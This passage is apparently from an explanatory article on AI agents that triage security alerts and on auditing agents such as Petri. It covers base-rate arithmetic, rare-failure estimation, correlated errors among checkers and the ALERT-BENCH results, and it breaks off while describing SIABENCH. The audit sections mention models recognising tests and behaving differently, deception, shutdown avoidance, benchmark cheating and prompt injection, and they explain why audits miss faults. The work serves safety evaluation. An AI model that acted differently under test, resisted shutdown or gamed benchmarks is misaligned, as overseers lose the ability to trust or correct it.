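# AI agents for threat detection and for auditing other AI models

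## What threat-detection agents and auditing agents do

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call, such as a database search, and reads the result until it has enough to write a report. Companies now use threat-detection agents to find attacks in an organisation's computer records, and auditing agents to examine other AI models, called target models, for hidden faults, security weaknesses and false performance scores. Both kinds of agent go through a great deal of harmless material to find the few items that matter, then give a verdict that somebody has to decide whether to trust.

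### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a SOC typically has two to ten members and often works round the clock. The team works from logs, the records that firewalls, servers, laptops and cloud services keep of their own activity, such as who logged in, which machine connected to which address, and which program started. Because these logs come from many places and in many formats, the SOC gathers them into a SIEM (security information and event management), a searchable store of logs and alerts.

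The SIEM also runs detection rules over the logs. Each rule describes something suspicious, such as one machine trying hundreds of network ports on another within a minute, and each match produces an alert. The rules need continual tuning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), warns that badly tuned rules can swamp a team with false alerts or fail to alert it to a real attack.

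Each alert then needs triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it to a person for deeper investigation. This usually falls to the most junior analysts, known as tier 1. In the usual division of labour, described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensic work and threat hunting, which means searching the records for an attack when no alert has pointed to one. A needless escalation wastes a colleague's time, but a wrong dismissal is more serious because it can let an attack carry on. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

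Nearly all alerts are harmless. The best measurement comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues. Their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed about 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's systems produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event with an innocent explanation. The exact shares will differ elsewhere, because this was one research centre with an unusually open network and the count left out alerts from software on individual machines.

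Much of triage consists of finding facts that explain the activity behind an alert. Moosmann and colleagues describe a benign trigger at a European SOC, where an internal machine probed the network and set off 15 alerts, backed by more than 2,000 logged events over four hours. The machine was the organisation's own security scanner, running a scheduled scan for weaknesses. An analyst who looked it up in the organisation's equipment list could close the case almost at once, but without that information the activity deserved a proper investigation.

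A SOC could cut the noise by writing narrower rules, but it might miss more attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching general characteristics of malicious behaviour create significantly more work for analysts. Rule writers use them because they are thought to catch more attacks. Even a noisy set of rules has gaps. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with their alerts, four had left no trace that the network alerts could detect. Better triage would not have caught those four, because triage begins with an alert.

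### From fixed rules to agents

Software took over parts of this work well before language models. Some programs apply fixed rules, while others detect anomalies by learning what normal activity looks like and scoring departures from it. Other programs rank alerts by risk or group those that seem to belong to the same attack. Many SOCs also use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform to run scripted playbooks, which carry out set actions, such as cutting a machine off from the network, when a particular event occurs. Tsegai and colleagues argue that in all these methods, somebody fixes the procedure in advance. If the evidence is inconclusive, the program cannot decide what else to look for.

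An agent uses the result of each search to choose the next one. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle as observing, reasoning and acting, repeated until the agent produces a final output. They also complain that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently, for anything from a single model with a few tools to a team of models that plan, execute and criticise. This matters when comparing results, because two products that are both called agents may investigate in quite different ways.

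### One alert, step by step

Suppose a company's detection rule raises an alert at 14:07 because a machine on the internal network has contacted 203.0.113.45, an outside address on a list of servers that criminals have used to control infected computers. The case is invented, but the tools come from an agent for a university security operations center (SOC) that Banstola, Irving and colleagues describe in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026).

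The agent fetches the alert and queries the SIEM, which shows that the internal machine 10.20.4.17 made the connection and sent a few kilobytes at 14:06. The agent then looks up the outside address with several reputation services. Two list it as malicious, but their latest report is five months old, and the others have no record of it. The old reports are weak evidence about who uses the address now, because criminals abandon servers and hosting companies rent the addresses out again.

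The internal address alone does not identify a device, because the network assigns a new one each time a machine joins. The agent searches the record of address assignments for 14:06 and finds a laptop's name and hardware number. The device register lists the owner, an accountant. A playbook would stop here if its writer had not foreseen this case, but the agent can search the SIEM again for the laptop's other activity. It finds that the laptop has connected to the same outside address every ten minutes since 11:26, shortly after an email attachment was opened on it.

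The agent escalates the alert and records its reasons, with the searches behind each: the regular contact, the attachment, and the old but relevant reputation reports. If the register had shown that the security team used the machine to study malicious software, the agent would have run the same first few searches, but it might then have checked that such a test was under way and recommended dismissal.

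In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues gave the agent a fixed set of read-only functions for retrieving tickets, searching logs and looking up records. It could not change the SOC's systems, so a bad run could only waste an investigation. The interface kept every search and raw result for an analyst to inspect, and the analyst made the final decision and signed the report. Other designs give the agent more authority. Gartner's *Innovation Insight* (2025), a market note by a firm that advises technology buyers, divides vendors into those trying to automate whole workflows and those trying to assist existing staff. It also describes agents that can carry out the response themselves by sending commands to other systems. How often an agent misses attacks matters more as it gains authority to dismiss alerts alone.

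### How to count the mistakes

An agent can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, and a few standard measures describe these errors. In an invented batch of 1,000 alerts, 20 come from real attacks. If the agent escalates 50 alerts and 16 of those are real, it has caught 16 attacks, missed 4, and raised 34 false alarms among the 980 harmless alerts.

| Measure | Definition | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
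| Recall | Share of real attacks that the agent finds | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-negative rate | Share of real attacks that the agent misses (one minus recall) | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are real | 16 of 50 = 32% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates | 34 of 980 = 3.5% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.46 |

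Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. The agent here has a low false-positive rate, wrongly escalating only 3.5% of harmless alerts. Its precision is also low, because harmless alerts are so much more common than attacks that they make up two-thirds of what it sends to a person. Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The agent gives the right verdict on 962 of the 1,000 alerts, while a program that dismissed every alert would be right on 980 and catch no attacks.

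The same measures apply to audits of AI models, with real faults in place of real attacks. Using them requires knowing which faults are real, which is often the hard part with an AI model.

### One audit, step by step

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

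An audit begins when a person writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary English of what to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example that tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under this seed, the auditing agent plays someone near the start of a manic episode who does not recognise it, and checks whether the target model will go along with irrational or destructive plans.

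The agent invents the scene from that paragraph. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and an opening message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. The agent then reads the target's reply and writes the next message, and the exchange continues for up to 30 turns by default. If a scene needs tools, such as an email account, the agent makes up the tools and their results, and no real code runs.

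The agent can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and change what the user says. For example, if the target urges the user to talk to someone trusted before doing anything, the agent can drop the detail about the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch, but the agent does, so it can compare the two replies and find out how much pressure it takes to change the target's answer.

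When the conversation ends, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) reads the whole transcript. It scores each quality under examination from 1 to 10 and justifies each score in writing, citing particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in qualities and more than 170 ready-made seeds. Some scores concern the audit itself, such as whether the scene was plausible or whether the auditing agent failed to run the audit properly. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores before trusting the rest.

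A person then reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic found in one of its own tests that a human reader was crucial to strong performance.

An auditing agent has to produce the evidence that the judge scores, whereas in alert triage the traces were already on the accountant's laptop when the agent arrived. An audit can therefore miss a fault because the agent never creates the situation that brings it out, or because the judge scores the result as harmless. In either case, the scores look as clean as they would if the model had no fault.

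A target model may notice artificial details in its surroundings, recognise that it is being tested, and behave differently from how it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Petri's judge checks for signs of it. Meridian Labs describes an add-on in *Petri Dish* that is meant to reduce it by auditing a model inside the coding software people actually use it with, including its real system prompt and tools.

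### Behaviour, resistance to attack and performance scores

Petri mainly examines how a model behaves in a given situation. Anthropic used its first set of seeds to test for deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, attempts to avoid shutdown and several other tendencies. Whether such behaviour counts as a fault can depend on the circumstances and on who is judging. For example, helping a user plan a road trip is ordinarily fine, but it can be a fault if the user shows signs of mania.

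Tests of resistance to attack examine what a model does when someone tries to make it misbehave. An attacker might phrase a forbidden request so that the model complies, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. Nie and colleagues separate research on agents as security workers from research on agents as targets of attack. An AI agent in a SOC belongs in both groups, because it does security work and reads material that attackers may have written. Success is usually easier to define here than in tests of behaviour, since the tester can check whether the secret leaked or the forbidden command ran, but a failed attack shows only that this attempt did not work.

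Auditors also check whether performance scores are true. Developers and buyers compare models by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A high score can be false if the model had already seen the answers, or if it satisfied the marking program without doing the task. Similarly, Nie and colleagues point out that a security agent's success on the final task does not show whether it used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permissions. To detect these problems, an auditor has to go through the record of how the model reached its answers, and perhaps run the tasks again.

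These categories overlap. A model that cheats on a benchmark has a behavioural fault as well as an inflated score. But passing one kind of audit is weak evidence that a model would pass another. A model can be honest with ordinary users and still be tricked by a hidden instruction, and a model that resists every attack may have done well on benchmarks because the answers leaked.

### What the promoters claim

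Gartner lists the benefits that recur across the market for agents in SOCs. The agents assemble timelines and maps of an attack so that investigators can decide sooner. They widen coverage by drawing context from many sources, whereas a playbook consults a fixed few. They are also said to save money by letting a team take on more work without hiring, although Gartner thinks smaller teams will find the expense hard to justify. Consistency is supposed to improve because junior analysts can carry out tasks in systems they have not trained on. Gartner drew on hundreds of conversations with organisations that were considering or evaluating these products, but also on vendors' demonstrations and customer case studies. The security vendor Sangfor has reprinted Gartner's note to promote its own product.

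The claims for auditing agents come largely from the people who build them. Anthropic says Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on effort, and that the range of possible behaviours is far beyond what people could test by hand. In a separate announcement, Anthropic promises comprehensive audits "with minimal researcher effort". These estimates of effort cover only labour. Meridian Labs says a full default run typically takes a few hours and requires "non-trivial" spending on model access. It bases its claim of consistency on the judge scoring every transcript against the same rubric.

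Little evidence supported either list. In October 2025, Gartner warned that the claimed benefits of SOC agents were "mostly unproven", and Anthropic called its first round of Petri results "both very provisional and extremely valuable".

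## Why rare events are hard for any detector or auditor

Some limits on these agents apply however good the underlying model is, because they come from the base rate, the share of real attacks or faults among everything an agent examines. When the base rate is low, most alarms can be false even if the agent rarely flags a harmless case, and an audit can easily end without encountering the fault it was meant to find.

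### Why most alarms can be false

An analyst who receives an escalated alert needs to know how likely it is to be a real attack. Across many alerts, that likelihood is the agent's precision. Suppose that a share *b* of alerts come from attacks, and that the agent has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. Out of all alerts, it correctly escalates a share *b* × *r* and wrongly escalates a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Its precision is therefore:

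precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. People often forget about *b* when they judge an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the rule to a small hypothetical network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and falsely flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower precision only from 66% to 58%. But if it falsely flagged one harmless record in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector's usefulness.

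The same formula applies to an AI agent. Tsegai and colleagues tested their experimental triage agent, AIDA, on a set of alerts in which 18% were attacks. It caught 218 of 225 attacks, a recall of 0.969, and wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate near 1.2%. The table applies these two rates to 100,000 alerts in which attacks are rarer.

| Base rate | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision |
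|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 17,440 | 960 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 1,170 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,170 | 0.8% |

At a base rate of one in 1,000, an analyst would open about 13 escalated alerts for each real attack.

The lower rows assume that rates measured for one system on one set of alerts hold in other settings. A second test, in which Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on another 337 alerts, offers a small check of this assumption. About 6% of these alerts were attacks. The original rates predict a precision of 84% there, and AIDA achieved 90.5%, because it wrongly escalated only two of 317 harmless alerts. Two false alarms are too few to show that the false-positive rate had changed, and both sets of alerts came from the same family of recorded data. The false-positive rate could be much higher or lower in an organisation with different software and habits.

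The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Nearly all the attack alerts in AIDA's main test came from an intruder scanning a website for weaknesses. At the research centre in Illinois, alerts from failed attacks far outnumbered those from successful ones. A SOC that counts every attempt as an attack therefore has a far higher base rate than one that counts only break-ins. If the second SOC used an agent that escalated every attempt, nearly all the escalations would be false alarms by that SOC's definition.

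### When to dismiss an alert

Precision describes a whole batch of escalations, but the agent has to decide about one alert at a time. Let *p* be the probability that this alert is an attack, given everything the agent has found. Let *M* be the extra damage if the SOC misses an attack, and *R* the cost of an analyst's review. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Escalating it costs *R* whether or not the attack is real. The agent should therefore dismiss only when

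*p* × *M* < *R*, which is the same as *p* < *R* ÷ *M*

Suppose a review costs $40 and a missed attack costs $200,000 on average. The agent should dismiss an alert only if the chance of an attack is below one in 5,000. Being 99% sure that the alert is harmless is not enough, because a 1% chance of losing $200,000 costs $2,000 on average, fifty times the price of a review. Dismissing an alert therefore requires much stronger evidence than escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues wrote this asymmetry into AIDA's instructions without giving figures. Before AIDA closes an alert, it needs either positive evidence of an innocent explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

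How much evidence it takes to bring the chance of an attack below one in 5,000 depends on the base rate. If 18% of alerts are attacks, the evidence has to cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 1,100. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, a factor of five is enough. A search that finds nothing may be weak evidence. If it would find traces in only half of real attacks, an empty result at best halves the odds.

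In AIDA's main test, 7 of the 1,017 alerts it dismissed were attacks, or about one in 145. With the invented costs above, that is far too many. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same error rates would leave only one attack in about 32,000 dismissals, which is easily acceptable. Most of that improvement comes from the rarity of attacks. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. A high share of correct dismissals is therefore weak evidence that a product is good unless the buyer knows the base rate.

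The cost rule assumes that the reviewer always recognises a real attack, which becomes less likely as false alarms accumulate. On a day with 100,000 alerts, AIDA's false-positive rate would give each of the nine people at the Illinois centre about 130 harmless alerts to review. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most people to have lost faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. An agent can also search again before deciding, which is worthwhile if the search takes little effort and its result could change the decision.

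### Rare behaviours in a model audit

An auditor faces the same shortage of real cases. If a model shows some behaviour with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An audit of 2,100 transcripts has about a 19% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 transcripts. If the behaviour appears in none of the 2,100 transcripts, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 700. At a rate of one in 10,000, the behaviour would still occur about 100 times in a million conversations.

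In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a small model before and after extra training to compare secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either version, so they could not tell from that result whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

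Auditors usually choose prompts that they expect to bring out the fault, which raises *p*, rather than sampling at random. Suppose a model encourages reckless plans only when a user shows signs of mania, that one conversation in 100 involves such a user, and that the model fails in 1% of those. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but an auditor who stages only conversations of that kind has a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 300 attempts. The audit's 1% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, so to calculate the overall rate, the auditor must also know how common such conversations are.

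Searching harder for a bad prompt makes this problem worse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by searching the wrong prompts. They instead forecast the risk from a modest sample of realistic prompts.

The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that drew a safe answer once may still have, say, a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If users send *n* prompts with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

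1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

When every prompt carries the same risk, this reduces to the earlier formula. In practice, a few prompts often carry much of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on them. The researchers measure the probability for perhaps 1,000 prompts and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They keep the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should fall close to a straight line. They extend the line to estimate the probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 without testing that many.

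When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to separate a remote risk from a likely one, but not to set a tight limit on the risk. Each forecast also extends a line fitted to only ten of the prompts, so an unlucky sample can skew it. The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

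Another approach is to alter the model so that the failure becomes common, measure the failure rate there, and use it to estimate the original model's rate. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training step by step and then extrapolate to the original model. Their estimates fell within a factor of three of a direct measurement in 37 of 41 cases, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled attempts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead give each failure less weight the more the alteration increased its likelihood. If the altered model produces a particular bad answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, but only on small models and for events whose true rates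 they could check.

Both techniques require access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside auditors may not have. More fundamentally, all these methods estimate the rate of a behaviour that somebody has already defined, so they cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

### Why a second checker may add little

A second checker, such as another agent that reviews every dismissal, helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But suppose one attack in ten leaves so few traces that each checker misses it 90% of the time, while each misses only 1% of the others. Each still misses about 10% overall, but together they miss about 8%. The second checker then catches fewer than a fifth of the attacks the first missed, compared with nine-tenths if their mistakes were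 unrelated.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the general case for programs that different people write separately to the same specification. On average, the chance that two such programs fail on the same input is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

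Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the 1980s, they used 27 programs written by students at two universities. Every program was right in more than 99% of a million tests. Two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that independence implies. Some of the shared faults were ordinary oversights. For example, more than one programmer forgot the case where three points lie on a straight line and the middle point is the corner of the angle.

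AI models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are departures from a narrow human majority. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared mistakes, especially among more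 accurate models and models from the same developer, so better models may be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

In alert triage, Tsegai and colleagues compared five ways of organising an investigation by the same model. All five missed the same 26 attacks, whereas their individual miss rates would imply at most about 10 shared misses if their errors were independent. But at least one method caught each of the other 199 attacks, so varying the method did recover many attacks that a single method missed.

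A checker that uses different evidence should help more, because different cases will be hard for it. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges vote on whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running some of each program's tests. One vote can change the verdict only when the judges split four to three, and most of the panel's errors were in cases with wider margins. Replacing a vote from the majority side in the close cases raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, but the test results alone gave 87.6%, so counting a good check as only one vote can waste much of its value.

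### Finding the actual error rates

The arithmetic depends on error rates that have to be measured separately. Axelsson had to assume a base rate because figures for real intrusions were hard to obtain. Recall is even harder to measure in a working SOC, since nobody counts the attacks hidden among dismissed alerts. The SOC could re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts, but if one in 32,000 conceals an attack, it would have to re-examine about 95,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Researchers can avoid that search by testing agents on alerts whose true causes they already know, although the mix of attacks and harmless activity may then differ from that in a real SOC.

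## Tests of alert triage with known answers

Researchers who test triage agents usually stage attacks on a test network, record its logs, and label each alert with its cause. The most detailed test of this kind for AI agents is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026 along with their agent AIDA.

### How ALERT-BENCH works

Tsegai and colleagues took four days of logs from a public set of recordings that list the intruder's actions. They replayed the logs in time order through a working SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would in a SOC. An alert counts as an attack if it matches an event on that list, and as harmless otherwise. The test uses a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are attacks. The intruder set off 126 of those by guessing folder names on a web server, 94 by scanning the WordPress publishing software for weaknesses, three by scanning for network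 services, and two by gaining administrator rights. Most of the harmless alerts record successful mail logins, generic warnings from a network sensor, or the start of an encrypted connection.

The agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns, and look up a machine's name. It then escalates or dismisses the alert and gives its reasons. The agent has to work out what to look for, whereas in many earlier tests the model receives a file that contains the relevant evidence.

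Tsegai and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, in five ways. Each method investigated every alert once.

| Method | How the model works | Attack alerts missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 0.622 |
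| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 (51.1%) | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 0.371 |

The simplest method did best but still missed two in five attack alerts. Its scores imply only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts, so its weakness was dismissing alerts too readily. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

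All five methods missed the same 26 attacks, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent. They also all caught the same 32, compared with about 4 expected from independent errors. Some attack alerts were evidently hard for this model whichever method it used, and others were easy. Twenty of the 26 missed attacks came from the WordPress scan. Two were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number, so the model could not have told them apart using the alert alone.

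### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Because ALERT-BENCH records every search and result, Tsegai and colleagues could look for patterns behind the missed attacks. The clearest was that both ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts much more often when none of their searches returned records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in those cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

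An empty search result is weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because the agent may have searched the wrong period or misspelt a name, or the intruder may have left no other trace. In 1,148 investigations across the five methods, the agent dismissed the alert without finding any records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after only empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Because most alerts were harmless, these dismissals were still correct 937 times, and the habit would be easy to overlook.

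These figures are correlations, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise for other reasons. But one comparison supports the researchers' interpretation. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found some records for 120 attack alerts, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. Much of ReAct's poorer overall result came from finding no records more often.

Self-review was the second problem. With Self-Refine, the model changed its verdict on 95 alerts, correcting 16 wrong verdicts and reversing 79 correct ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, raising false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification missed 54 of the 121 attacks caught before the review. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine reversals, the model retrieved no new records and changed its verdict on the same evidence.

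The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though a wrong dismissal is the more serious mistake. The number of searches differed by at most a quarter in either direction. Four of the five methods made fewer successful searches before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

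### How AIDA divides the work

Tsegai and colleagues try to fix these faults with AIDA, which splits an investigation among four components. The components share a ledger and can add entries to it but cannot delete any.

The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to look for. After at most five searches, it must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records each one as successful, empty or failed, so that a broken query does not look like an absence of evidence.

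The Adversary, another call to the model, then challenges the proposed verdict. It receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, because the researchers wanted to avoid the kind of self-review that had gone badly. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing. The Judge then weighs the proposal and the challenge, and can close the case or send the Strategist back for more evidence, for up to three rounds. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating one.

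In one case, the alert recorded a successful mail login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account from one internal address within three minutes, took this for an automated attack, and proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no connections from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

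On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958 and missed 7 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the true share of attacks. It also caught 23 of the 26 attacks that every earlier method had missed. It made 4.79 searches on average before dismissing an alert, compared with 2.27 before escalating one, so the requirement for stronger evidence changed how it investigated. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the cheapest method. At AIDA's price, triaging every alert at the Illinois research centre would cost roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day.

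### Where AIDA's improvement came from

The debate in AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) usefully reduced false alarms but did not catch any additional attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all of them harmless alerts that the Strategist had proposed escalating, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The Strategist had already proposed escalating all 218 attacks that AIDA caught.

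A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts gave a similar result. The Strategist alone scored an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for full AIDA, and used less than a fifth as much text. The two had the same recall, and the difference in F1 could be due to chance. The Judge did matter once there was an Adversary. False alarms rose from one to nine when the researchers let the Adversary make the final decision instead of the Judge.

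The Strategist's instructions are one likely reason it did so much better than the earlier methods with the same model and the same searches. The researchers told it that a scan may leave no sign except the text of the alert, that a search that finds nothing does not make an alert harmless, and that traces of an attacker's tools are enough to justify escalation. This is sound advice, but it also closely fits the attacks in this test. The researchers refined AIDA's instructions on 170 separate alerts from the same four-day recording. They did not try giving the same advice to Direct-Prompt, so the test does not show how much of the improvement required AIDA's structure.

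The choice of model also mattered. Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, matched GPT-4.1's score of 0.952 on the 300 alerts. Other open models did much worse in the same structure, with the larger GPT-OSS 120B scoring 0.717 and Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.098. A SOC that cannot send its logs to an outside company may therefore be able to run a capable agent itself, but it could not choose the model by size.

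### A two-rule filter would have done better

The make-up of ALERT-BENCH raises a more basic doubt, because at least two of its detection rules produced only attack alerts. By the paper's count, the rule that fires when a web server reports a faulty request produced 187, and the rule that fires when such errors repeat from the same source produced 33.

A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed all others would catch 220 of the 225 attacks with no false alarms, without using a language model or investigating any alert. Its recall of 97.8% and F1 score of 0.989 would both be higher than AIDA's.

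This calculation uses the published table, not a new experiment, and relies on knowing the answers in advance. A SOC shouldn't filter alerts this way, because faulty programs and mistyped addresses set off similar errors all the time on a public website. But the calculation shows that a high score on this sample requires little more than recognising a web scan. Tsegai and colleagues note that the attacks are concentrated in these rules, but they don't compare AIDA with a simple filter. They left out classifiers trained on labelled alerts because those need training data from the organisation concerned. That is a reasonable limit on the study, but it doesn't address whether a simple filter would do as well.

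The five attack alerts outside the web scans are more informative, because they are the only part of the main test in which an agent had to do something that the filter could not. AIDA caught only one of them. It missed all three alerts from the scan for network services and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. The researchers say that five alerts are too few to estimate a rate.

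Results from a second recording, of a different staged attack that included password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with its instructions unchanged. With so few attack alerts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissing it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed because they had the same incomplete evidence.

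A miss rate per alert can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than a count of missed attacks would. The 220 web alerts came from two bursts of scanning by one intruder, and an analyst might need to see only one alert from each burst to discover the intrusion. Direct-Prompt missed 91 alerts but escalated many from both bursts. AIDA missed far fewer alerts but let the whole network scan pass.

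### Newer models on easier evidence

GPT-4.1 was well over a year old when ALERT-BENCH appeared, so its errors may be weak evidence about current models. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Their benchmark, SIABENCH, includes 135 triage alerts, 55 from attacks and 80 harmless. They cut two public collections of network traffic into files of about 10,000 packets, ran two standard detection programs over them, and labelled each alert by checking it against the collections' records. The agent receives the alert and the matching traffic file, can run analysis tools on the file, and must decide whether the alert is real.

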